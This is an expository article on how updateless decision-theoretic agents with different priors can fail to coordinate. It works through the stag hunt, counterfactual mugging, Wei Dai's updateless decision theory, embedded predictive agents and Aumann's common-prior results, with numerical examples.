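# Coordination Between Updateless Agents with Different Priors

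## The stag hunt, updateless choice and what a prior is

Coordination between updateless agents with different priors is a problem on the border of decision theory, the study of how one agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to all the ways the world might be before it takes any evidence into account. In the usual picture of rational choice, an agent revises these probabilities as evidence comes in and then picks the action that is best according to the revised probabilities. Such an agent is called updateful. An updateless agent instead uses its prior to pick a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make, and follows that policy whatever it observes. Wei Dai and other contributors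 to LessWrong, an online discussion forum, developed the idea from 2009 onwards. Part of its appeal was that agents who reason alike might cooperate without communicating, but agents who reason alike can still have different priors.

### The stag hunt

In his *Discourse on Inequality*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau described men hunting a deer. The hunt succeeds only if each man stays at his post, but Rousseau thought each would run off without scruple after a hare that came within reach. Game theorists later turned the story into a game. In the version in Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*, two hunters choose separately between Stag and Hare. A hunter who chooses Hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 4 if the other also chooses Stag, and nothing otherwise.

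| | Second hunter: Stag | Second hunter: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: Stag** | 4 and 4 | 0 and 3 |
| **First hunter: Hare** | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

Two of the four outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone. If both hunt Stag, a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt Hare, a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0. Each hunter's best choice therefore depends on what the other does, so each has to guess. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player does not need to guess, because betraying the partner gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

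If a hunter gives probability *p* to the partner choosing Stag, the expected payoff of Stag is 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, while Hare yields 3 for certain. Stag is therefore better when *p* is above 3/4, which is the game's confidence threshold. Even a hunter who thinks the partner is 70% likely to choose Stag expects 2.8 from it and does better with Hare.

The equilibrium in which both hunt Stag is payoff-dominant because both hunters do better there than in the other equilibrium. The one in which both hunt Hare is risk-dominant because a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to choose either expects 2 from Stag and 3 from Hare. If a share of the stag were worth more than 6, that hunter would expect more than 3 from Stag, and the Stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, mutual benefit conflicts with personal risk, and rational players,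 as Skyrms puts it, "need a measure of trust" to reach the better outcome.

David Hume's two men in a rowing boat are also in a stag hunt, since they get nowhere unless both pull, and one who pulls alone wastes his effort. Some prisoner's dilemmas also become stag hunts when the players meet repeatedly. In one of Skyrms's examples, there is always a 60% chance of another round, and each player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Over the whole run, two cooperators get an expected 7.5 each and two defectors get 5 each, while a cooperator who meets a defector gets 4 and the defector gets 7. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, and the confidence threshold for cooperating is 2/3.

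A hunter can't work out *p* from any of this. Two hunters who are used to hunting hare would each have to change their beliefs about the other before they went after the stag, and Skyrms observes that rational-choice game theory, as usually conceived, doesn't explain how or why they would. An updateful hunter would revise the prior using everything learned so far. A puzzle with only one chooser makes it easier to see what an updateless hunter does.

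### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov set the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays out $1,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed heads. The coin has landed heads, the game will never happen again, and Omega is asking. (Nesov's own prize was $10,000, and his coin fell the other way round. The smaller prize leaves the argument as it was.)

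An updateful agent sees heads, raises its probability of heads to 1, and compares losing $100 with losing nothing. It refuses. An updateless agent ranks the two policies by the prior, in which heads and tails still have equal weight:

- pay if asked: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450
- refuse if asked: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

So the agent pays, knowing that the coin fell heads and that it will never receive the $1,000. This is a cross-branch choice, in which an agent gives up something in the situation that occurred to gain something in a situation that did not.

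The argument for refusing to pay Omega is that the agent loses the money and gets nothing back. The argument for paying is that a minute earlier, before the toss, the same agent would have wanted itself to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the two most common theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (which judges an act by what it brings about) and evidential decision theory (which judges it by what it would be evidence for), both refuse when the moment comes, although a follower of either would have agreed to the deal before the toss. It calls this a dynamic inconsistency. But an agent that foresees its own refusal and plans around it never departs from any plan. That agent could still use a binding contract, such as one that fines it $1,000 if it fails to pay, whereas an updateless agent would pay without one. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree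 about whether to do it from the agent's position before the toss, and Nesov closed by asking whether paying counts as winning.

The prediction does not have to be perfect, because paying is the better policy as long as being a payer raises the chance of getting the $1,000 by more than ten percentage points. The prior matters much more. An agent whose prior gave heads more than 10/11 would refuse, and it would be just as updateless as one that pays. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a second being, No-mega, which rewards exactly the people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also pays $1,000, and the agent's prior gives probability *q* to meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is then worth 450(1 − *q*) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000*q*, so paying is better only if *q* is below 9/29, or about 31%. Another reader thought No-mega seemed like cheating.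 Perhaps it is, since nobody has a reason to expect such a being, but that is itself a judgement about the prior.

### Dai's proposal

*Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's puzzle to 19 March 2009 and Dai's answer, the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to 13 August of the same year. The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". In it, Dai set out to combine ideas from discussions on the forum with some of his own. He took the point of view of a decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sense data and must return an output Y. He then asked what follows from S returning Y.

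Part of the answer is that every program that runs S on X will receive Y. Dai added that if another program always gives the same output as S, even with different code, the choice of Y also settles what that program does. Dai called these the logical consequences of a choice. They are the basis of what people now call logical correlation, in which two agents' choices depend on each other because both run the same or similar reasoning, with no causal contact between them. Similarly, two calculators of the same make show the same answer to 17 × 23 although no wire joins them. Omega's prediction relies on logical correlation, since Omega reasons its way to what the agent would do. A stag hunt between two exact copies in exactly the same situation would too. Both copies would make the same choice, so each would only compare 4 with 3 and would run no risk of hunting alone.

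Dai left open how an agent should work out logical consequences that it cannot prove. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for them. The algorithm stores a list of programs that the universe might be, a probability for each program, and a measure of how good each possible run would be. When it receives an input X, it returns the output with the highest expected value over the whole list. X never changes the probabilities on the list, which Dai treated as part of the agent's preferences.

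An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can depend on observations in as much detail as one likes. One such policy is "Stag if the partner is at his post, Hare if he has left it". *Towards a New Decision Theory* works through a case with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red, and a standard scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy, judged in advance over all the orders in which the balls might come out, is to answer with the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red and the agent answers 5/10, 4/9, 3/8. A Bayesian who updated on each draw would give the same answers.

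The two agents agree because, once two red balls are out, all the orders that begin with a white ball score the same whatever the agent says next, so they drop out of the updateless agent's comparison. A Bayesian gets the same result by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the others. The two disagree only where an answer given after one observation changes the payoff in a case where the agent would have observed something else. Omega's predictions create that link between heads and tails. Another difference, which matters for everything that follows, is that an updateless agent always uses its prior to judge which policy of learning is best. It can adopt a very flexible policy, but it cannot later reverse that judgement.

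### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai reported a fault in his own procedure. In his example, Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under the 2009 procedure, each copy looks at its own input and works out what would follow from each possible output. For the copy that sees 1, choosing A might imply that the other copy chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B would then imply that the other chooses B, so the copies would always match and get nothing. Alternatively, choosing A might imply that the other chooses B, and choosing B that the other chooses A. Both options then appear to bring $10, so the copy may as well take A. But the copy that sees 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they again get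 nothing. In both cases, the copies fail at a task that any two people could manage by agreeing beforehand.

Dai's repair was to have the agent set its input aside and choose a whole policy first. There are four policies: both numbers lead to A, both lead to B, 1 leads to A and 2 to B, or 1 leads to B and 2 to A. The last two earn $10 for each copy. The agent settles on one of them by some fixed rule, say the first on the list, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the number it has seen. The other copy settles on the same policy and looks up the other entry. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the repaired procedure as a formula. For every policy *f* the agent computes

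EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where the sum runs over all the histories *E* that the world might have, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of history *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how good that history is. The agent picks the policy *f*\* with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns *f*\*(X). The whole calculation comes before any input, so in principle the agent needs to do it only once.

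Copy 1 gets its $10 because copy 2 has arrived at the same *f*\*, which requires both copies to have the same M, the same U and the same rule for breaking ties. If copy 1 had settled on "1 leads to A, 2 to B" and copy 2 on "1 leads to B, 2 to A", both would choose A and get nothing. Dai offered the repair only for agents that already have the same source code and the same preferences. His 2009 design counts the prior among the preferences, so the copies must share a prior too. Because logical correlation had proved too weak to get two copies of one agent to a good result, he suspected that it could not be relied on to bring agents with different code and preferences to a fair one. He has since grown more doubtful about the whole approach, writing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was unsure whether updateless decision theory was even on the right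 track. Among its open problems he listed commitment races, in which each side feels pressure to bind itself early, before it learns something that would make it yield.

### What a prior is

The prior for a coin or an urn is uncontroversial, but an updateless agent's prior has to cover everything, including what sort of universe it lives in and what other agents are like, before the agent has observed anything. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world. He argues that weights assigned before any observation should express total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information. One well-known candidate treats the world as the output of a universal computer, a machine able to run any program, that reads a random string of input. But there are many universal computers, each gives more weight to somewhat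 different worlds, and the choice among them needs some basis. Saying that evolution has built a reasonable prior into people's genes does not help, because one can then ask what prior evolution started from.

Dai considered several readings of the weights. They could be beliefs about which possible world is real or, if all the worlds are real, about which of them one is in. They could also measure how real each world is, if worlds can be real to different degrees. Dai leaned towards a reading on which the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, because values, unlike beliefs, are allowed to be arbitrary. One reader objected that a person might then as well care only about the worlds where everything turns out pleasantly. Dai replied that this is not what people care about, and asked whether the reader would start buying lottery tickets once persuaded that all possible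 worlds are real.

The question came up again in the discussion under Dai's 2023 post, where Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, had sketched a theory of her own. Dai said he would find it pretty unsatisfying if the choice of prior in her theory turned out to be merely subjective. Kosoy replied that a prior clearly is subjective and that no single one is correct. She said that agents with a given prior tend to do well in the universes that prior makes likely, and that no prior is superior across all universes. Nobody in the exchange had a method that would lead every careful reasoner to the same prior. If no such method exists, two agents can start from different priors without either having made a mistake.

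Game theorists usually avoid the problem of different priors by giving the players a common prior, which all of them share and know they share, so that their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. Economists disagree about whether this assumption is justified. Agents who start from different priors have a prior mismatch, which may remain even after they pool their evidence. For example, one hunter might initially think a stranger is 2/3 likely to cooperate, while another thinks the probability is 1/2. Both then see the same evidence, which is twice as likely if the stranger is a cooperator. The first hunter moves to 4/5 and the second to 2/3, and the stag hunt's threshold of 3/4 lies between them.

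## How two identical reasoners with different priors choose incompatible policies

The two hunters who ended up on either side of 3/4 saw the same evidence, updated by the same rule and compared payoffs in the same way. They differed only in their priors. An updateless agent does not revise its prior, but it still needs one, so two updateless agents with different priors can diverge too.

We can treat the agents' reasoning as a function F that takes a prior, the rules of the game and the agent's payoffs, and returns one policy. McAllister's formula is a function of this kind. Two agents that both use F and start from the priors P₁ and P₂ follow the policies F(P₁) and F(P₂). These policies must match if the priors are equal, but they may differ if the priors differ. Similarly, two identical calculators give different answers if someone enters 17 × 23 into one and 17 × 24 into the other, though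 neither is broken.

Whether two such agents run the same program depends on whether the prior counts as part of the program. Dai's 2009 design keeps the list of possible universes and their probabilities inside the algorithm, so agents with different lists run different programs, and Dai's argument that one agent's choice settles what the other does no longer applies. The list could instead be given to a shared program as data, but the argument would still fail because each agent would run the program on different data. Either way, an agent that finishes its reasoning has learned which policy follows from its own prior, while its partner will act on the policy that follows from a different one.

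Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note the same dependence in a theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world. They say that changing either an agent's planning procedure or the weights in its prior changes its policy. This is a little too strong for a simple game, which has infinitely many possible priors but only a few policies. In the one-shot stag hunt, a hunter has two policies, and every prior that gives the partner's cooperation a probability above 3/4 leads to hunting the stag. Hunters at 0.8 and 0.95 therefore choose the same policy. A mismatch between priors causes harm only when they fall on different sides of a threshold.

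Agents with similar but not identical priors will often choose matching policies, and an agent's own conclusion is some evidence about what its partner will conclude. The strength of that evidence depends on how far apart the agent thinks the two priors might be, which is also part of its prior.

### A stag hunt with partial matching

An example constructed for illustration shows how this can go wrong. Two hunters play the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Each gives credence *c* to the hypothesis that the partner's choice will match, whichever way the hunter chooses. If the hypothesis is false, the hunter expects the partner to choose Stag half the time. A hunter who chooses Stag therefore expects the partner to do so with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)/2, and

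expected payoff of Stag = 4 × [*c* + (1 − *c*)/2] = 2 + 2*c*.

Hare yields 3, so Stag is better when *c* exceeds 1/2.

| Credence *c* in a match | Chance that the partner joins a hunter who chooses Stag | Expected payoff of Stag | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 2.6 | Hare |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | either |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 3.6 | Stag |
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | Stag |

When a trusting hunter with *c* = 0.8 meets a wary one with *c* = 0.3, the trusting hunter expects 3.6 from Stag, hunts the stag and gets 0. The wary hunter expects only 2.6 from Stag, takes the hare and gets 3. Both used the same formula and did the arithmetic correctly. Two trusting hunters would have got 4 each, and two wary ones 3 each. Only the trusting hunter is worse off because of the mismatch, since the wary one gets 3 in any case.

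The example works even if the hunters don't treat their own choices as evidence about their partner's. A follower of causal decision theory would reject *c* and consider only how likely the partner is to choose Stag. Two such hunters who put that probability at 0.9 and 0.65 would also choose differently.

Knowing about the difference helps the trusting hunter, but the pair still fails to catch the stag. Suppose the two credences are common knowledge, so that each hunter knows both, knows that the other knows both, and so on. Each can then run the shared calculation on both numbers and find that 0.8 leads to Stag and 0.3 to Hare, so neither can still believe that their choices match. Each is left with the other part of the prior, in which the partner chooses Stag half the time. Stag is then worth 4 × ½ = 2 to both of them, so both choose Hare, and the trusting hunter gets 3 instead of 0.

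This last step depends on what each hunter expects from a partner whose choice isn't tied to their own. If both were confident that such a partner would choose Stag, both would choose it and their expectations would be correct. Common knowledge of the priors gives the trusting hunter a reason not to choose Stag alone, but the stag hunt still has both equilibria. In this example, both hunters end up at the risk-dominant one because each is assumed to give such a partner a one-half chance of choosing Stag.

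### The pledge game

The hunters in the stag hunt agreed on what each outcome was worth but disagreed about the partner. Updateless agents can also disagree about what the outcomes are worth, because they count situations that did not occur when they value a policy. The pledge game, a second constructed example, is a two-player version of counterfactual mugging.

The world turns out to be either Red or Green. In Red, each of two agents can pay 1 but gets nothing for it in that world. In Green, a reliable predictor works out what each agent would have done in Red and gives each of them 10 if both would have paid, and nothing otherwise. The agents cannot communicate.

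Let *g* be the probability that an agent's prior gives to Green, and *q* its confidence that the partner's policy is to pay. A policy of refusing is worth 0. A policy of paying is worth

−(1 − *g*) + 10*gq*,

since the agent loses 1 in Red and gains 10 in Green if the partner is also a payer. Paying is the better policy when *q* exceeds (1 − *g*)/(10*g*).

| Prior on Green, *g* | Confidence needed to pay | Value if both pay | Value of paying alone |
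|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.05 | impossible (1.9) | −0.45 | −0.95 |

The confidence an agent needs in its partner before paying reaches 1 when *g* is 1/11, so an agent that gives Green a lower probability never pays, however sure it is of its partner. Above 1/11, the game is a stag hunt between policies, where both paying and both refusing are equilibria and paying alone is the worst result. But the agents expect different payoffs because their priors differ. A small chance that the partner will pay justifies the risk for an agent at 0.5, while an agent at 0.1 gains so little from joint payment that it needs to be nearly certain of its partner.

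Suppose an optimist with *g* = 0.5 is paired with a pessimist with *g* = 0.1. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that the partner's prior on Green is below 1/11, in which case the partner never pays. Otherwise each expects the partner to pay, so both have a confidence of 0.7 that the partner will pay. For the optimist, paying is worth −0.5 + 3.5 = 3, so it pays. For the pessimist, paying is worth −0.9 + 0.7 = −0.2, so it refuses. As a result, the optimist loses 1 in Red, and the predictor pays neither agent in Green.

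The optimist feared that its partner could never be persuaded to pay, but it was wrong, because the pessimist would pay if it were sure its partner would too. The pessimist refuses because it both doubts the optimist and has a low prior on Green. By its own prior, each agent prefers both paying to both refusing (4.5 to 0 for the optimist, 0.1 to 0 for the pessimist), so an agreement on a joint policy could repair the game, as a later section explains.

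Suppose the world is Red, both agents see this, and each knows that the other sees it. Two updateful agents would each set the probability of Green to 0, see that paying 1 brings nothing, and refuse. The updateless optimist and pessimist go on using 0.5 and 0.1, so their thresholds stay at 0.1 and 0.9. The optimist pays and the pessimist refuses, even though they agree about everything that has happened, because they still give different weights to the Green world that did not happen.

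### When choosing a policy gives the same answer as updating

Evidence can bring updateless agents together, even though it doesn't in the pledge game. In ordinary choices, such as Dai's urn, an updateless agent's policy responds to evidence just as an updateful agent would.

Let *x* stand for what the agent observes and *w* for the state of the world, and suppose that the payoff depends only on the state and on the action the agent takes after its actual observation. The value of a policy *f* under the prior is then

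EU(*f*) = Σₓ P(*x*) × [ Σ_w P(*w* | *x*) U(*w*, *f*(*x*)) ].

The outer sum runs over observations, and the bracket for each observation contains only one piece of the policy, the action *f*(*x*) for that observation. The agent can therefore make each bracket as large as possible without affecting the others. The action that does so is the one with the highest expected payoff under P(*w* | *x*), the probabilities revised in the light of *x*. An updateful agent picks exactly that action. (If several are equally good, the two agents might break the tie differently.)

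In the pledge game the sum doesn't split up this way, because the payoff in Green depends on what the agent would have done in Red. The bracket for Green therefore contains the action for Red. An agent that maximised the Red bracket alone would refuse, and would lose money in Green.

When the sum splits, shared evidence affects updateless agents as it affects anyone else. After one piece of evidence, the hunters in the previous section had probabilities of 4/5 and 2/3. A second piece of the same strength raises these to 8/9 and 4/5. Both are now above 3/4, so both hunters will hunt stag with the stranger. Two updateless hunters with those same priors would choose policies of hunting stag after two such signs, so they would act the same way. This holds as long as the stranger's behaviour doesn't depend on what the hunters would have done after different signs. Whether enough evidence always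 makes beliefs converge is part of the debate over common priors.

Evidence can also help in the pledge game if it arrives before the colour appears. Suppose both agents first hear a forecast that is nine times as likely when Green is coming as when Red is. In Green, the predictor considers what each would have done in Red after hearing the same forecast. A policy can now prescribe paying after this forecast and refusing after any other. The loss in Red and the gain in Green then both occur only in cases where the forecast came, so the agent weighs them by the probabilities of Red and Green given the forecast. This reduces the confidence it needs in its partner to a ninth of what it was, or 0.1 for the pessimist and about 0.01 for the optimist. The forecast gives neither agent any reason to think its partner less willing to pay, so both still have a confidence of at least 0.7, and both pay.

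Seeing Red cannot reduce the mismatch in the same way. An agent that decides what to do on seeing Red is also deciding what the predictor will find in Green, so it cannot drop Green from the comparison. The mismatch therefore remains when the evidence separates two branches linked by the payoff, though other evidence can still reduce it.

### How common such links are

Links between branches can arise without a being like Omega. Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless reasoning about logic with Abram Demski, argues that situations equivalent to a counterfactual mugging are normal when agents deal with each other, though he grants that almost nobody will ever face the mugging itself. A driver who will swerve whenever the other one drives straight at him gives the other a reason to do it, so what he would do on seeing an aggressive opponent affects whether he sees one. The payoff after one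 observation then depends on the action he would take after another, and the sum no longer splits into a separate part for each observation.

Every updateless agent in such a situation must decide how far its actions should depend on what it learns about the other side. More dependence lets it respond well in some cases but exposes it to exploitation in others. Soto claims that no rule for striking this balance holds regardless of what the agent believes. Agents with different priors will strike it differently, and they must do so before the interaction that might have taught them better. They may then play very different policies and fail to coordinate. This is the same argument as the one about F, with the degree of responsiveness to the partner as the output. Soto argues only that this can happen, and does not estimate how often real agents' priors would differ enough to matter. *Equilibrium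 and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* also doubts that agents would arrive at the same priors by default.

Soto is interested in very capable AI systems. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, expects such systems to be clever enough to avoid wasteful outcomes. Soto replies that some tasks get harder as the players get better, such as beating a copy of oneself at Go rather than a human. The comparison fits bargaining, where a cleverer agent may also find cleverer ways to get a larger share. It fits the stag hunt less well, because a hunter gains nothing by outwitting a partner who is willing to hunt stag. The remaining difficulty in the stag hunt is simpler, since a better reasoner makes fewer mistakes in computing F but still has to compute it from its prior.

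### Agents that predict their own actions

The constructed examples stipulated the credence in a matching partner as part of the prior. Meulemans and colleagues have a theory of where such a credence might come from and how experience would change it. Their agents are updateful, so the theory bears on what similar agents can infer from their similarity and not directly on updateless choice. They set aside functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory, partly because it was hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly.

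In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, an agent has a prior over whole universes, each of which specifies how everything in it behaves, including the agent. Standard theories of learning agents instead separate the agent from its environment, so the agent is uncertain about the environment but treats its own policy as something it chooses from outside. An agent with a prior over universes predicts its own actions as well as its observations. When it acts, it updates on that action, ruling out every universe in which it would have done something else. If the remaining universes mostly contain a partner who acts the same way, the action is evidence about the partner. The agent follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action with the best expected outcome conditional on taking it.

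These agents are distinctive only in how their prior connects an agent's policy with its environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing the probability of a universe with the product of the separate probabilities of its two parts, the agent's policy and the environment. If the two are equal for every universe, the agent's own behaviour gives it no evidence about anyone else, so it gains nothing by reasoning about its similarity to other agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that treats itself as separate from the world.

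The main example of cooperation is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent remembers every earlier round but cares only about its payoff in the current one, so it has no reason to fear retaliation. It assigns prior probability α to its partner having the same policy, and 1 − α to the partner's policy being drawn independently from a wide class of policies. All the policies are deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same action.

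Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against an independent partner, whatever that partner does. Cooperating earns 1 more against an identical partner, because both make the same choice and get 2 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks its partner is more likely to be identical than independent.

Suppose both agents have defected for *k* rounds. Let *m_k* be the probability that a policy drawn from the class would defect in all *k* rounds against a partner who also defects. If the partner has the same policy, the record needs only one policy of this sort, so its probability is *m_k*. If the partner is independent, it needs two, and its probability is *m_k*². The odds of an identical partner against an independent one are then α to (1 − α)*m_k*, and the agent cooperates when

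α > *m_k* / (1 + *m_k*).

At the start *m*₀ is 1, and the agent needs an α above 1/2 to cooperate at once. Each further round of shared defection lowers *m_k* or leaves it unchanged, because a longer record can only rule out policies, and the α needed for cooperation falls with *m_k*. If α is above the level that this threshold approaches, the agents defect for a while, then conclude that they are probably alike and cooperate from then on. Otherwise they defect forever. Two agents can thus reach cooperation without communicating, using their shared defection as evidence that they are alike, but only if they began with a strong enough belief that they were.

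In Meulemans and colleagues' example, both agents have the same α, the same probabilities for policies and the same way of breaking ties, so they follow the same policy and act alike in every round. In a variation constructed for illustration, one agent has α = 0.6 and the other 0.3, with everything else equal. In the first round, the agent at 0.6 is above 1/2, so it cooperates and gets 0, while the agent at 0.3 defects and gets 3. Identical deterministic policies cannot give different actions in the first round, so both agents now know that they are not identical. Each then takes the other to be independent, and both defect forever.

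Two agents with a prior of 0.6 would have cooperated from the first round. Two agents with a prior of 0.3 would have started cooperating once *m_k* fell below 3/7, if it ever did. Each agent would have done well with a partner that shared its prior, but the mixed pair does badly because one was ready to cooperate before the other. The priors did not need to be equal, since agents at 0.6 and 0.9 would both have cooperated from the first round and continued to do so. But a single round with the agents on opposite sides of the threshold was enough to destroy the belief that later cooperation depended on.

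Meulemans and colleagues give reasons to expect a large α. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple universes would give it more weight. They also prove that a universal prior of this kind always connects an agent's policy with its environment to some degree. These reasons do not determine the exact value of α, and agents that measure simplicity on different universal computers could start with different values, possibly on different sides of the threshold.

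In a repeated game where every agent sees all the actions and knows its own payoffs, each agent's predictions come to match what actually happens if its prior gives some weight to the true universe, including its actual partner. The agents then approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each follows the best policy by its own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. They do not need a common prior for this. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be such equilibria. In more general environments, any set of deterministic policies is one, given suitable beliefs, because an agent that never deviates never learns what would have happened if it had.

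The embedded equilibrium is a stronger notion, in which the agents judge possible deviations by the same correct account of how their policies depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents in repeated games approach this equilibrium, assuming they all start with the same prior over universes.

The assumption of a shared prior returns when Meulemans and colleagues construct agents whose priors are wide enough to include one another. This is hard because a universe that contains a partner also contains the partner's beliefs, which are about universes containing the first agent. One of their solutions is a predictor that programs inside the predicted universe can consult about its own predictions. They list two drawbacks: all the agents that use it have the same prior, and the agents can plan only a limited distance ahead. The alternative, an older construction called a reflective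 oracle, allows different priors but gives arbitrary answers about programs that run forever without producing an output. With it, agents with different priors can learn to predict each other, but the theorem about embedded equilibrium does not cover them.

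## The common-prior assumption and the case against it

The strongest theorem of Meulemans and colleagues holds only if all the agents start from the same prior. Game theorists have relied on a similar condition since John Harsanyi published *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* in 1967 and 1968. Harsanyi wanted to analyse games in which players do not know each other's payoffs, and so need beliefs about those payoffs, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without end. He replaced this endless series with a chance move at the start of the game that assigns each player a type, which fixes the player's payoffs and beliefs. Players see only their own types, but they all know the probabilities of the assignments, so each can work out what to believe about the others.

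For example, some hunters might like hare so much that they never hunt anything else. If 20% of hunters are like this and the rest all choose Stag, an ordinary hunter expects 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 from Stag and chooses it too. If 30% are like this, Stag brings at most 2.8 and ordinary hunters also choose Hare. Harsanyi's method works as long as both players accept the same figure. If one believes 20% and the other 30%, they would not both accept any single chance move as the start of their game.

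Under the common-prior assumption, as Aumann (1987) stated it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, all players agree on the probability of every state of the world before they learn anything. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, although Harsanyi also considered players with different priors, a situation he called the "inconsistent case". Aumann noted that few economists had followed Harsanyi in considering that case. They used common priors to study auctions, insurance, bargaining, securities trading and much else, usually without comment.

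### Agreeing to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event probability *a* and Ben gives it probability *b*. Then some fact E is also common knowledge and guarantees that they have these probabilities. Ann may have seen any of several things consistent with E, but her probability for the event would be *a* after each of them. Her prior probability for the event given E is an average of these probabilities, so it is also *a*. By the same reasoning, Ben's is *b*. If they share a prior, their probabilities given E are the same, so *a* equals *b*. If their priors differ, *a* and *b* can differ too.

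Suppose Ann and Ben both start out thinking a stranger has a 1/2 chance of being cooperative. Each then privately sees one sign that shifts the odds by a factor of two. Ann's sign is favourable and raises her estimate to 2/3, while Ben's is unfavourable and lowers his to 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw. The two signs cancel, so both return to 1/2.

Now suppose Ann and Ben are instead the hunters who started at 2/3 and 1/2. They saw the same favourable sign and moved to 4/5 and 2/3. Telling each other these numbers does not change their estimates, because neither saw anything the other missed. Ann will hunt stag with the stranger and Ben will not, and each can know exactly why the other disagrees. They could even bet on whether the stranger will cooperate. If Ben sells Ann a ticket for 0.75 that pays 1 if so, Ann expects to gain 0.05 and Ben expects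 to gain about 0.08.

### Rational players who share a prior

Aumann's 1987 paper used the common prior to explain why rational players should end up in an equilibrium. The standard definition of equilibrium, due to John Nash, does not explain how players would come to know what the others do. Aumann assumed that each player has a prior and chooses the best action given their information, and that all this is common knowledge, but he did not assume that players know what the others do. He proved that if the priors are also the same, the players are in a correlated equilibrium.

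A correlated equilibrium is easiest to picture with a go-between who picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by disobeying while the others obey.

In Aumann's example, two players can each yield or stand firm. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The go-between picks each of the three outcomes in which somebody yields with probability 1/3. A player who hears "yield" knows the partner is equally likely to have heard either instruction, and expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from standing firm. A player who hears "stand firm" knows the partner will yield, and gets 7 from standing firm and 6 from yielding. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5. If they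 randomised separately, the best equilibrium with equal payoffs would give them 4⅔ each.

The players don't need a real go-between, because the unknown state of the world fills that role. In Aumann's model, a state includes everything that any player might be uncertain about, even the action each player takes. Each player knows their own action, and if they are rational, no other action would do better given what they know. This is the same as having no reason to disobey the go-between. The shared prior supplies the one set of probabilities that the definition of correlated equilibrium requires.

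In the stag hunt, this limits how often two rational players can fail to match. Write P(SH) for the prior probability that Ann chooses Stag and Ben chooses Hare, and likewise for the other outcomes. When Ann chooses Stag, she must expect at least as much from it as from Hare:

4 P(SS) ≥ 3 [P(SS) + P(SH)], so P(SS) ≥ 3 P(SH).

When she chooses Hare, the comparison runs the other way:

3 [P(HS) + P(HH)] ≥ 4 P(HS), so P(HH) ≥ ⅓ P(HS).

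Ben's choices give the same conditions with P(SH) and P(HS) exchanged. P(SS) must therefore be at least three times each mismatch probability, and P(HH) at least a third of each. If *m* is the larger of the two mismatch probabilities, the hunters match with probability at least 3*m* + *m*/3 = 10*m*/3 and mismatch with probability at most 2*m*. Matching is at least 5/3 times as likely as mismatching, so the probability of a mismatch is at most 3/8.

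The hunters reach this limit when the probabilities are as follows:

| | Ben: Stag | Ben: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Stag** | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| **Ann: Hare** | 3/16 | 1/16 |

These probabilities result if each hunter independently chooses Stag three times in four. With a different confidence threshold *t*, the same steps give a limit of 2*t*(1 − *t*), which is at most 1/2.

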